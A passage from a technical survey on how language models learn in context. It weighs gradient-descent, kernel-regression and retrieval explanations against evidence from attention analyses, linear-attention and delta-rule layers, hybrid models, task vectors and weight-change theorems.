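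Long training on eight examples also tends to overfit them. Accuracy on AGNews after fine-tuning rose from 42% with 8 examples to 69% with 512. The experiments show that in-context learning differs from fine-tuning a model for many passes on the same few examples, but they are weak evidence about whether it differs from a single small gradient step.

### What the order of the examples can rule out

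Changing the order of the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer. Shen and colleagues use this to test whether in-context learning is equivalent to a given algorithm. They prove that if it is, reordering the examples must change the algorithm's output by the same amount as the model's. Standard gradient descent averages the error over all the examples before each step, so their order doesn't affect its output.

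Researchers put eight AGNews examples in ten different orders and measured how much LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied. The order mattered for in-context learning, which rules out an exact match with standard gradient descent on the model's weights, where order makes no difference.

Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent depends on order if it uses one example at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' experiments. The construction by Akyürek and colleagues also processes the examples one by one. Shen and colleagues had partly addressed this point by also testing stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples per step, and Adam, a widely used variant that adapts the step sizes. They found in-context learning significantly more sensitive to order than either. This counts against those two methods as they ran them, but the sensitivity of any such method depends on its learning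 rate and on which weights it changes.

Most language models are causal, so each position can use information only from earlier positions. The model can therefore use the first example when it processes the second, but not the reverse. According to 2023 analyses described by Gan and colleagues, this restriction turns the gradient-descent constructions into online gradient descent, which updates after each example with steps that never shrink and isn't guaranteed to reach the best solution. The gradient account therefore predicts that the order of examples should matter in a causal model, although this doesn't establish that it correctly predicts how much it matters.

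Order is just as much of a problem for kernel smoothing, because a weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Han and colleagues concede that their account can't explain why the order of the examples affects the model's answer. One possible explanation is that order changes the vectors that earlier layers compute for each example, so a later layer could apply a formula that ignores order and still give a different answer. Order sensitivity is therefore good evidence against either formula applied directly to the raw examples, but not against either formula applied to those vectors.

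### Two meanings of gradient descent

The tests on real language models mostly concern gradient descent on the model's own weights, whereas the toy studies concern gradient descent on a linear rule or kernel predictor that exists only for the duration of the prompt. Deutch and colleagues point out that researchers had used the same term for both.

For a linear rule, the gradient of the squared error is a short sum that one attention layer can compute, but the gradient for a whole language model involves every layer, in reverse order. Deutch and colleagues mention a construction in which a transformer trains a smaller transformer during its forward pass, but they know of no evidence that this happens in real models. LLaMA-7B could therefore fail every test of implicit fine-tuning and still fit a small temporary rule to the examples in its prompt.

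This possibility doesn't make the toy results evidence about language models. In the toy studies, researchers trained models directly on regression prompts, and each prompt contained nearly everything needed to find the rule. By contrast, no method could work out "peso" from only the two examples in the prompt "Japan → yen, India → rupee, Mexico →". The model must have learned Mexico's currency during training, and the examples only show which fact about Mexico to give.

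It's unclear how gradient descent would apply to this prompt. We would have to specify which vectors represent the countries and currencies, what kind of rule connects them, and what error the gradient steps reduce. The toy studies don't answer these questions, because they start with numbers and a known family of rules. Their closest matches to gradient descent were also for linear attention on linear rules. A gradient step in that setting is only a few matrix multiplications, so finding one there is weak evidence that a large nonlinear network does gradient descent.

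### Kernel smoothing as an ideal prediction

Han and colleagues wanted to explain language models trained on text. In their theorem, the training data is the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and produces a token at each step. Each task has its own starting state. A prompt consists of independent examples of one task, separated by a delimiter such as a line break.

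The theorem also assumes that a delimiter always sends the process to the start of some task, and that the tasks differ enough for the examples to reveal which one the prompt contains. Real text meets these conditions only roughly.

For a piece of text $x$, a matrix $T_x$ gives the probability of producing $x$ while moving from each hidden state to each other one. Han and colleagues write the entries of $T_x$ as one long vector $\phi(x)$ and define the kernel

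$$k(x, x') = \phi(x)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \phi(x')$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of these vectors in the training text. Two inputs are similar if they have similar effects on what is likely to come next.

The theorem limits how far kernel smoothing with this kernel can be from the best Bayesian prediction. One part of the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The other part is constant in $n$ and depends on how much text about this task differs from the training text as a whole. The theorem therefore guarantees that many examples will bring the two predictions close together only if the task is fairly typical of the training data.

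The proof uses a slightly different formula from the theorem. Instead of dividing by the sum of the similarities, it divides by the number of examples:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e(y_i)\, \phi(x_i)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \phi(x_\star)$$

Here $e(y_i)$ is a vector with a 1 for the label $y_i$ and zeros elsewhere. The formula also describes one preconditioned gradient step from zero for a linear rule with input $\phi(x)$. This step has the same form as the one that single layers of linear attention learn in the toy studies. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer the kernel description to the gradient one.

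The kernel regression formula describes an ideal predictor, not a transformer, but Han and colleagues argue that a transformer could plausibly compute it. Exact Bayesian inference would require a chain of about $2n$ matrix multiplications, which they consider infeasible for a network with a fixed number of layers. Kernel smoothing needs only one attention layer, once earlier layers have computed a suitable vector for each example.

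### Averaging labels with GPT-J's attention

Han and colleagues tested the kernel regression account by examining GPT-J's attention on SST-2, a sentiment classification dataset. Much of the attention went to the start of the prompt and the last few tokens of the test input, but some was concentrated on the examples' labels, as kernel regression would require.

They then tried to predict GPT-J's answers from one attention head at a time. For each head, they weighted each example by the head's strongest attention to any part of it, added up the weights for each label, and chose the label with the largest total. The best head matched GPT-J's answer 89.2% of the time and the correct answer 86.4% of the time.

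Some agreement is inevitable because both methods are usually right. Han and colleagues report an accuracy of 89.6% for GPT-J. If its mistakes were unrelated to the head's, the two would agree about 79% of the time. The actual match is clearly better than that, but it is the best result from 448 heads. When Han and colleagues used the same head for six datasets, it matched between 62% and 82% of GPT-J's answers.

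The results for MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, are hard to reconcile. Kernel regression with the best head gave the correct answer 97.4% of the time, and GPT-J did so 38.3% of the time. Two methods with those accuracies can agree on at most 41% of cases, but the best head's reported match with GPT-J is 63%. The figures may come from different heads or test cases, but if they don't, at least one of them must be wrong.

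Han and colleagues also checked what the attention measures by giving GPT-J each input on its own and comparing the next tokens it predicted. The heads that best matched GPT-J's answers tended to attend to examples with similar predictions, though the correlation was weak. Probes could recover the labels from value vectors and GPT-J's predictions from key vectors. GPT-J therefore has the components that kernel smoothing needs. But Han and colleagues didn't alter or remove the heads to see whether GPT-J's answers changed, so they haven't shown that it relies on them.

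The kernel account explains some practical findings. Examples similar to the test input help most, as they would in a similarity-weighted average. Changing the names of the labels changes the output because, on this account, the model averages the labels.

Han and colleagues concede that, besides the effect of order, they can't explain why language models often do well when the examples have random labels, even though a weighted vote over random labels should produce random answers. They suggest that models also use other cues in the text, which fits with Pan and colleagues' finding that models can recognise a familiar task without using the pairing of inputs and labels. Kernel smoothing may therefore be only part of the explanation.

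They also say that their formula is one of "infinitely many" equivalent forms. Because the formula depends on an unknown hidden Markov model, they could test only some of its consequences. A journal published a version in 2025 with the more modest title *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective*.

### Learning functions from numbers in a prompt

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since they date from 2022 to 2024 and used language models with at most 7 billion weights. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) applied the numerical set-up of the toy studies to newer models trained on text, mainly from the Qwen-3 family, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights.

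For each number of input coordinates from one to four, Akata and colleagues drew 200 random functions from each of four Gaussian processes, some of which produce smooth functions and others very rough ones. Each prompt contained up to 49 noisy examples of a function, written as text, and the model had to predict the function's output for a new input. They compared the model's errors with those of Gaussian process regression, which makes the same predictions as kernel ridge regression, and those of a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the output of the closest example.

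The language models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian process regression as the number of examples grew, and were well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule. The two larger models did better than the smallest one, but did not differ significantly from each other. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models aren't simply repeating answers from the prompt.

The nearest-neighbour rule is a weak baseline here, however, because the noise had the same variance as the functions. Even if the prompt contains an example exactly at the test input, copying its noisy answer gives an expected squared error of twice the noise variance, the same as always answering zero. Gaussian process regression is a stronger baseline, but a method that averages several nearby answers, such as kernel smoothing, might also come close to it on such noisy data. Akata and colleagues didn't include kernel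 smoothing as a comparison, so their experiments can't distinguish it from kernel ridge regression.

They also asked which kernel best accounts for the models' predictions. With one input coordinate, a kernel for rough functions fitted best, even when the true function was smooth. With three or four coordinates, a kernel for smooth functions fitted best. The one-coordinate result is uncertain because rough kernels allow a wider range of predictions. Even predictions from Gaussian process regression with a smooth kernel scored better under a rough one. Correcting for this sometimes reversed the result, but the models still appeared to expect functions that vary over short distances.

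Further training on smooth functions moved the predictions closer to those of smooth kernels and reduced the errors on new functions. So a language model's prior over functions depends on its training, as the bandwidth and the ridge penalty did in the toy models.

Good predictions don't show that a model has learned a general method. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) makes this point about in-context regression, using experiments in which transformers trained on least-squares problems failed when the distribution of prompts changed. The same caution applies to the results of Akata and colleagues, who measured what the models predicted but not how the models produced those predictions.

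### A small subspace that carries the task

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, intervened inside a language model, which Han and colleagues had not done. Their theory starts with linear rules whose weights $w$ vary in only a few directions. If $w = U\beta$, where $U$ has $r$ columns, a model needs to estimate only the $r$ numbers in $\beta$, even if the inputs have thousands of coordinates. They prove that ridge regression splits into a regression on the $r$ relevant coordinates and a leakage term from the irrelevant ones. The leakage is small if the relevant and irrelevant coordinates are nearly uncorrelated and there are enough examples.

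They looked for something similar in Llama-3-8B, with prompts containing 12 examples of a factual relation, such as countries and their capitals. With good examples, the model answered 66% of the questions correctly. With corrupted ones, for instance with the labels shuffled, it answered 40%. Tang and colleagues then copied activations at layer 30 from a run with good examples into a run with corrupted ones:

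| Activations copied | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% |
| Task-related subspace | 73 | 60.5% |
| Everything outside the subspace | 4,023 | 40.0% |
| All | 4,096 | 65.5% |

Less than 2% of the dimensions restored 79% of the lost accuracy. In another experiment, copying activations from a run on a different relation switched 58.8% of the answers to that relation. With random subspaces of the same size, or subspaces from unrelated tasks, no more than 3.3% switched.

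This is strong evidence that the subspace affects the model's answers, but weaker evidence that it contains a rule. Tang and colleagues chose the subspace because it correlated with the target outputs, and it comes from a layer near the end of the network, where the model may already have computed much of the answer. Copying these activations could therefore transfer part of the answer instead of a rule for finding it.

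As the number of examples in the prompt rose from one to ten, the position within the subspace depended less on which examples the prompt contained. This pattern is consistent with estimating a task from noisy data, but many estimation methods would produce it. Tang and colleagues state that their regression theory doesn't prove how a transformer learns in context.

### Kernel regression by design

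Some models use kernel regression because their designers built it in. Tabular foundation models are transformers trained on large numbers of artificial tables. Given a new, partly labelled table, they use the labelled rows as in-context examples and fill in the missing labels without changing their weights.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the small neural network that makes the final prediction in one of these models, TabICL, with an explicit weighted average of the known labels. In one version, a Gaussian kernel sets the weights by comparing the vectors that earlier layers have computed for each row. Users can then see how much each row contributed to a prediction.

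Across 55 datasets, this version averaged 82.87% accuracy, compared with 82.91% for a version trained further in the same way but with the usual neural network at the end. Requiring the final step to be kernel smoothing therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. Averaging the labels of exactly five rows gave 81.28%. Ordinary nearest-neighbour prediction on the raw data, with a similar number of neighbours, was about five percentage points worse, so the vectors from the earlier layers account for much of the accuracy.

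Those vectors depend on the whole table, including its labels. The weights in the final average can therefore change when the labels change, so the full model isn't a linear smoother, even though the final average looks like a textbook kernel method. The earlier layers could even fit a rule to the labelled rows and then place each new row close to rows with the label that the rule predicts. The same ambiguity affects Han and colleagues' results for GPT-J. A head in the middle of a network may average labels by similarity, but almost any calculation in the earlier layers could have produced that similarity.

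## Does the model keep the examples or a summary of them?

Current language models do both. Layers with softmax attention keep a record of every position in the prompt, while layers with linear attention keep a summary of fixed size. Several large models from 2026 use both kinds of layer. For simple tasks, experiments show that a single vector can replace all the examples.

The retrieval and learning descriptions seem to differ physically in what the model stores. A model that looks up answers needs the examples when it makes its prediction, while a model that has learned a rule could discard them and apply its learned state, a summary of the examples, to any test input.

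### What each kind of attention stores

A softmax attention layer stores the key and value vectors from every position in the key–value cache. Suppose each of 10,000 examples takes up one position, and each key and value vector has 128 numbers. One attention head then stores $10{,}000 \times (128 + 128)$, or 2.56 million numbers. Linear attention can replace all of them with the matrix $M = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$, which has $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$ entries however long the prompt is. With fewer than 64 examples, the cache is smaller than $M$.

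The small matrix can't return everything that went into it. In the running example, with $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(1,1) \to 3$, the sum is $(5,3)$. Looking up $(1,0)$ gives 5 instead of 2, because the lookup also adds the second example's 3, and looking up $(1,1)$ gives 8 instead of 3. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, point out that keys must be at right angles to avoid this interference, and a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such keys. They trained models to store random pairs and return the value for one key. With keys of length 64, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Softmax attention did better than every linear variant, though training it to full convergence was difficult above 500 pairs.

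A better way of filling the matrix would relax the need for keys at right angles but wouldn't remove the limit. Once there are more than $d$ keys, some are linear combinations of others, and the matrix's outputs for those others determine its outputs for the combinations. This is harmless if the answers follow a linear rule, since a matrix that contains the rule returns the right answer for any number of examples. It is a serious problem for arbitrary pairs, such as names and telephone numbers. So the limit on a fixed-size state depends on both the prompt's length and how much of the prompt a rule can explain.

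### The same layer, with or without the examples

Linear attention gives the same output whether a program scores the stored pairs one by one or builds $M$ first, as the earlier algebra showed. In practice, programs often do some of each. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, describe a standard way to train such layers, which splits the text into chunks. If the current chunk starts just after position $c$, the output at position $t$ is

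$$\text{output}_t = M_c\, q_t + \sum_{i=c+1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_t)$$

leaving out the factors that make older pairs fade. The first term uses a summary of everything before the chunk, and the second compares the query vector with the individual pairs inside it. The length of the chunks affects speed but not the output. With a single chunk as long as the prompt, the layer works entirely by comparison, and with chunks of one position it works almost entirely from the summary. Inspecting the computer's memory would therefore reveal which program someone had written to run the layer, and nothing about the function that the layer computes.

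Softmax attention can't exactly replace the examples with a summary. Ren and Liu write a softmax layer as one gradient step on a linear model, but the exponential kernel, like the Gaussian one, needs infinitely long vectors, so no computer could store the learned state. Finite vectors only approximate the kernel, and in Schlag and colleagues' recall test, an approximation based on random features never reached zero error.

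However, a method that has to keep the examples isn't necessarily doing retrieval. Kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel solves for a best fit, but it also needs every example input at prediction time. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* covers such methods by defining a learner as anything that can train and predict, whatever it stores in between. Under this definition, softmax attention is a learner whose training consists of adding each new pair to a list. Storage distinguishes parametric methods, which have a fixed number of coefficients, from nonparametric ones, whose memory grows with the data.

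### Layers designed as learners

Some researchers build the learned state into the layer on purpose. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks in which a "slow" network, with weights fixed after training, rewrites the "fast" weights of another network as it reads its input. Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention is equivalent to this design, apart from normalisation. The matrix $M$ holds the fast weights, and the slow weights produce the keys and values that change it.

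Seen this way, linear attention has an obvious defect, because it can only add. If a prompt pairs the key $(1,0)$ with 2 and later with 7, the layer returns 9. Schlag and colleagues replaced the sum with the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The layer first looks up the value that $M$ currently returns for the new key, then corrects $M$ by a fraction $\beta$ of the error:

$$M_{\text{new}} = M + \beta\,(v - M k)\, k^\top$$

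This update is one gradient step on the squared error for the newest pair. The slow weights compute a new $\beta$ at each position, so a trained model can vary how strongly it writes. With $\beta = 1$, the second lookup above returns 7, which is right if the new value replaces the old one, as when someone changes their telephone number. Least squares would return 4.5, which is better if 2 and 7 are noisy measurements of the same quantity.

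The change also helped with ordinary text. In models with about 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia articles, the delta rule reduced perplexity from 38.3 to 35.5, compared with 34.1 for a standard transformer. The difference was much larger when models with 90 million weights carried their state forward without a reset. Linear attention then had a perplexity above 260, while the delta rule reached 29.4. Transformer-XL, which keeps activations from earlier text, scored 65.5 with the same amount of memory and needed about eight times as much to reach 30.1. With 48 times as much it reached 25.5, so storing the history still gave better results when enough memory was available.

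*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* generalises the idea by making the state of each test-time-training layer a small model, either linear or a two-layer neural network, which the layer trains on the prompt to predict values from keys. Linear attention computes every gradient at zero weights, so its updates don't correct errors left by earlier ones. Recomputing the gradients from the current weights every 16 tokens lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, more than any other change the paper tested, so these corrections evidently help predict text.

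MesaNet goes further and solves the whole regression at every position. It keeps two matrices, $G = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ and $H = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$, with older pairs fading, and outputs

$$G\,(H + \Lambda)^{-1} q$$

where $\Lambda$ sets the penalty on large coefficients. This is ridge regression on everything the layer has read, and it doesn't need the pairs themselves, because $G$ and $H$ contain all that the squared error depends on. The layer finds the solution with conjugate gradients, an iterative method for linear equations. With zero iterations it is just linear attention with forgetting. The main experiments used 30, but letting the solver stop when its answer was accurate enough cut the average to about 9 with no loss in performance.

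The running example shows how the layers differ as memories. The delta rule here reads $(1,0)$ first and uses a step size of $1/\|k\|^2$, which makes the newest pair exact:

| Layer | Lookup at (1,0), stored answer 2 | Lookup at (1,1), stored answer 3 | Numbers kept after $n$ examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Delta rule | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| MesaNet with a negligible penalty and no forgetting | 2 | 3 | 6 |
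| Softmax attention, $\omega = 1$ | 2.5 | 2.73 | $3n$ |

The softmax layer keeps both examples but returns neither answer. The two dot products are equal at $(1,0)$, so no choice of $\omega$ would help. Wang and colleagues recommend rescaling the key and query vectors to length one, which many large models already do to stabilise training. The nearest key then always gets the largest weight, and a large enough $\omega$ recovers the stored answer almost exactly.

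### One recipe for all of them

Wang and colleagues derive most of these layers from a framework they call test-time regression, in which a designer chooses how to weight the errors on the stored pairs, what kind of function to fit, and how to solve for it. Layers that use the delta rule are usually called DeltaNet, and "gated" layers also give older pairs less weight.

| Layer | Weight on each pair's error | Function fitted | Solver |
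|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Equal | Linear | One gradient step from zero |
| Gated linear attention | Higher for recent pairs | Linear | One gradient step from zero |
| DeltaNet | Equal | Linear | One gradient step per new pair |
| Gated DeltaNet | Equal, plus a ridge penalty | Linear | One gradient step per new pair |
| MesaNet | Higher for recent pairs, plus a ridge penalty | Linear | Solved almost exactly |
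| Softmax attention, keys of length one | Higher for keys similar to the query vector | A constant | Solved exactly |

The last row shows why softmax attention has to keep its pairs. Fitting a constant by weighted least squares gives a weighted average, which is kernel smoothing. The weights depend on the query vector, so each test input gives the layer a different regression problem, which it can't solve before that input arrives. The other layers can do their fitting in advance.

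Keeping the examples until the test input arrives has advantages. Wang and colleagues ran several layers with no trained weights on a sequence of 256 steps whose behaviour changed a quarter of the way through. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys no longer resembled the new ones. Ordinary least squares kept using the old data, and its error stayed high to the end. Forgetting the old data would have helped, but a layer that forgets has to select what to drop before it receives the test input.

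### Large models that keep both

The MesaNet experiments suggest that each kind of memory suits different tasks. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues trained one-billion-weight models that differed only in the layer that moves information between positions. On benchmarks that require finding a fact in the prompt, MesaNet averaged 41.8% and the transformer 52.3%. With 100 examples of unscrambling words, MesaNet scored 10.1% and the transformer 7.0%. The first result is expected, given the limit on exact recall. The second is weaker evidence because it comes from two tasks on which every model did badly, and because the transformer did better at translating from examples.

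Developers have responded by combining the two kinds of layer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of a softmax attention that stores keys and values in compressed form. Kimi Delta Attention is a version of Gated DeltaNet with finer control over forgetting. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, describes its memory as one $128 \times 128$ matrix instead of a cache that grows with each token. The model accepts prompts of about a million tokens. At that length, an ordinary softmax head of the same width would store 268 million numbers.

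The design comes from *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025), which reports that a smaller model with the same kind of mixture did better than one with only full attention, while reducing the cache by up to 75%. Other developers have made similar choices. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, combines Gated DeltaNet with a sparse form of attention, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum (2026). Li Na (2026) reports in the Chinese technology site Leiphone that 34 of the 45 layers in GLM-5.3-Flash, another Chinese model, also use the Kimi design. According to hfviewer, a site that catalogues models, 29% of the new models it added in one quarter of 2026 had linear-attention layers, up from almost none a year earlier.

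*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) classifies nearly all such layers as fast weight programmers that differ only in their update rules. A delta-rule layer takes gradient steps while it processes the prompt because its designers built them in. But its training pairs are keys and values computed at every token, which need not correspond to the user's input–answer pairs. A mixed model has both kinds of memory available for any prompt, so researchers have to intervene on the model to find out which one it uses for a particular task.

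### Replacing the examples with a vector

Hendel and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether a language model still needs its examples after processing them. Suppose the prompt is "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →". They would run the model on it and copy the activations at the last arrow from one of the middle layers. Then they would run the model on "Kenya →" alone and replace its activations at the arrow in the same layer with the copied ones. The model would tend to answer "Nairobi". The first prompt has to end with a different country because the copied activations might otherwise contain the answer.

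They called the copied activations a task vector. Across 18 tasks, including translation, grammar and factual relations, the models with the vector in place of the examples kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither, the models scored 10 to 20%. For tasks like these, a few thousand numbers from one position evidently hold most of what the model learns from the examples.

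Todd and colleagues (2023) traced where this information comes from. They ran a model on many prompts for the same task and averaged each attention head's output at the last position. They then inserted these averages, one head at a time, into prompts with shuffled labels and found that a small number of heads restored the right answer. The sum of those heads' average outputs, which they called a function vector, made the model perform the task without examples, and even in the middle of ordinary sentences unlike the original prompts.

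Todd and colleagues found that these heads attend strongly to the answers in the prompt. One of the models they studied was GPT-J, in which Han and colleagues had interpreted attention to the labels as kernel smoothing, though the two teams may have been looking at different heads. A function vector comes from averaging over prompts with many different test inputs, which largely removes any effect of the test input's similarity to particular examples. The vector still works, so matching the test input to similar examples, as the kernel account describes, can't be essential for tasks where a function vector is enough.

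A successful transplant shows that the vector is sufficient, but not that the model relies on it when the examples are present. Tang and colleagues restored most of a model's lost accuracy by copying a small subspace, but they warn that such interventions can steer a model without identifying what it normally uses. Sia and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing normal operation. They gave language models examples of translation and then blocked all attention to those examples from a chosen layer onwards. Blocking made almost no difference if it began beyond a certain depth, so the later layers no longer needed the examples, even though they were still in the cache.

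Most of the tasks in these studies had probably appeared in the models' training. A vector for "give the capital" may only have to identify a skill already in the weights, as the vectors in Gibson and colleagues' small transformers identified a stored Markov chain. Such a vector would summarize the examples, but with very little information, and it is little evidence of whether a model could encode a new rule in the same way.

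### Which attention heads matter

The main alternative to function vectors is the induction head, which needs the prompt at the moment of prediction. It works by simple retrieval, finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that contains "Hakuna Matata" and later "Hakuna", where the head supplies "Matata". Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might account for most in-context learning.

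Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors by switching off each kind in 12 language models. Switching off the function-vector heads reduced accuracy on few-shot prompts much more, especially in the larger models. They also found that many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. They suggest that learning to copy may help a model develop the more abstract mechanism.

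This is better evidence of what models normally depend on than a transplant is, and it favours a summary. Retrieval is still involved, because a function-vector head has to read the stored examples to produce the output that later layers use.

### Where one vector is not enough

Task vectors fail on some tasks that models can do with examples. Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that a task vector acts like a single made-up example, formed by combining the real ones. With linear attention, one made-up example can replace a whole prompt when the answers are single numbers. In the running example, one gradient step on the full prompt gives the coefficients $(2.5, 1.5)$. A prompt with the single example $(2.5, 1.5) \to 1$ gives the same coefficients, and so the same prediction for every test input.

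This stops working when the answers are vectors. Suppose the task is to swap two coordinates, and the examples are $(1,0) \to (0,1)$ and $(0,1) \to (1,0)$. The matrix $M$ performs the swap for any input. With one example, $M$ would be $v k^\top$ and every output would be a multiple of $v$, so no single example can produce a swap.

Dong and colleagues predicted that task vectors would fail in language models for the same reason, and tested tasks that mix a mapping with its inverse, such as translating in both directions. The models handled these with examples in the prompt, but not with a single task vector. Tikhonov and colleagues (2025) found something similar across about 3,000 tasks on Llama-3-8B. How well task vectors worked varied widely with the kind of task, and complex tasks depended on several vectors, each for a different part of the task. A summary spread over many positions is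 harder to tell apart from the examples themselves, since the cache also holds one key and one value for each position.

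## When does calling it gradient descent say anything?

Describing in-context learning as gradient descent is informative only if researchers specify the loss and the update rule before they look at the updates. If they can choose the loss afterwards, any sequence of weight changes can be called gradient descent. This matters when interpreting a 2025 theorem that expresses the effect of any prompt as a change in weights, even in an untrained network.

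### A prompt as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network, the small network in each block that processes every position separately. Let $a$ be the vector that reaches this network at the test position when the prompt contains only the test input, and let $a_C$ be the vector that reaches it when the examples are there too. The network first multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. To get the same output without the examples, it would need a change $\Delta W$ such that $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$. One solution is

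$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

Multiplying this by $a$ gives $W(a_C - a)$, because $a^\top a = \|a\|^2$, and adding $Wa$ gives $Wa_C$. The matrix has rank one, meaning it is a column multiplied by a row. In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward network, so the full result needs a matching change to a bias.

In the running example, von Oswald and colleagues' construction leaves $(2, 1, -6.5)$ at the test position. Without the examples, the vector would be $(2, 1, 0)$. Let $W$ be the single row $(0, 0, -1)$, which reads off the prediction 6.5. Then $W(a_C - a) = 6.5$ and $\|a\|^2 = 5$, so

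$$\Delta W = \frac{6.5}{5}\,(2, 1, 0) = (2.6,\ 1.3,\ 0)$$

The new row, $(2.6, 1.3, -1)$, gives 6.5 for $(2, 1, 0)$, as the theorem requires. For other test inputs it goes wrong:

| Test input | Layer with the examples | Weight change for (2,1), no examples | Rule from one gradient step, (2.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| (0,1) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| (1,−2) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

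The weight change is therefore not a learned state, because each test input needs its own. For linear attention, Dherin and colleagues show where this dependence comes from. With $M = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ as before, and $q$ as the test input's query vector, the change is

$$\Delta W = W M\,\frac{q\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

$M$ can be applied to any test input, but the fraction keeps only the part of the rule that lies along the current input. Here that part is $(2.6, 1.3)$, the projection of $(2.5, 1.5)$ onto $(2, 1)$.

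Other changes would work at $(2,1)$, such as $(3.25, 0, 0)$ and $(2.5, 1.5, 0)$. Dherin and colleagues choose theirs because it has the smallest sum of squared entries, 8.45. The sum for the reusable change, $(2.5, 1.5, 0)$, is slightly larger, at 8.5.

The theorem holds for any prompt and any weights, and for other layers that read context, such as recurrent networks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to every position and block, and the proof shows why the theorem is so general. The formula connects any two vectors that could enter the feed-forward network, wherever they come from, as long as the first isn't zero.

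Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, derive similar weight changes for Gemma, Llama and other current language model designs. They asked Gemma 3, with 1 billion weights, for a weather forecast for Mars. With the changed weights and no prompt, the model produced the same tokens as with the prompt. With less precise arithmetic, only 87.5% of the tokens matched until they switched to a more stable formula. These experiments test the algebra and its rounding errors, but they can't show that the model learns this way. To find the changes for each token, the researchers first had to run the model with the full context. They say that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer executes this learning algorithm.

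### Any change of weights is a gradient step

Dherin and colleagues next add the prompt's tokens one at a time, which gives a sequence of weights $W_0, W_1, \dots, W_n$. They show that each change in the weights is a gradient step with learning rate $1/\|a\|^2$ on a loss specific to that step.

The same is true of any sequence of numbers. Suppose a weight goes from 1 to 5 and then to 2. With a learning rate of 1, the first change is a gradient step on the loss $-4w$, and the second is a gradient step on $3w$. In general, if $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$, then the loss

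$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\,\text{trace}(G_i^\top W)$$

has the gradient $-G_i/h$ everywhere, so a step with learning rate $h$ adds exactly $G_i$. (The trace here multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds them up.) Nobody can write down this loss without already knowing $G_i$.

Dherin and colleagues themselves say that the gradient form is less informative than the gradient's structure, which measures how much each new token changes the attention output. This could help researchers see which parts of a prompt matter, but they could make the same measurement without mentioning gradients.

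The sequence isn't unique either. In an appendix, Dherin and colleagues describe a second one, which moves the first token's effect into the weights while the later tokens are still in the prompt. In the running example, if each example counts as one token, the original sequence reaches $(0.8, 0.4, -1)$ after the first example, and the second reaches about $(0.16, 0.08, -1.36)$. Both end at a prediction of 6.5, so two different sequences of weight updates can describe the same forward pass.

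Naming the loss in advance is not enough if the preconditioner, the matrix that multiplies the gradient, can still be anything. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove that small updates that reduce a loss can be written as the negative gradient multiplied by a symmetric positive definite matrix, which is one that turns every vector by less than a right angle. For example, if the negative gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the actual update is $(1, 5)$, then

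$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 5 & 26 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

although most of the update has nothing to do with the gradient. Shoji and colleagues list in-context learning among the cases their framework covers, with the network's layers as time steps. They take their result to support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. But if the matrix can differ at every step, "preconditioned gradient descent" means little more than that the loss goes down. Ahn and colleagues' result about linear attention says more than this, because their matrices are part of the trained weights and stay the same for every prompt.

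A claim that a method performs plain gradient descent on a single loss can be false. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) give an example from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Policy gradient methods adjust the program's parameters to increase its expected reward, but many versions leave out a factor that gives later time steps less weight. Nota and Thomas prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

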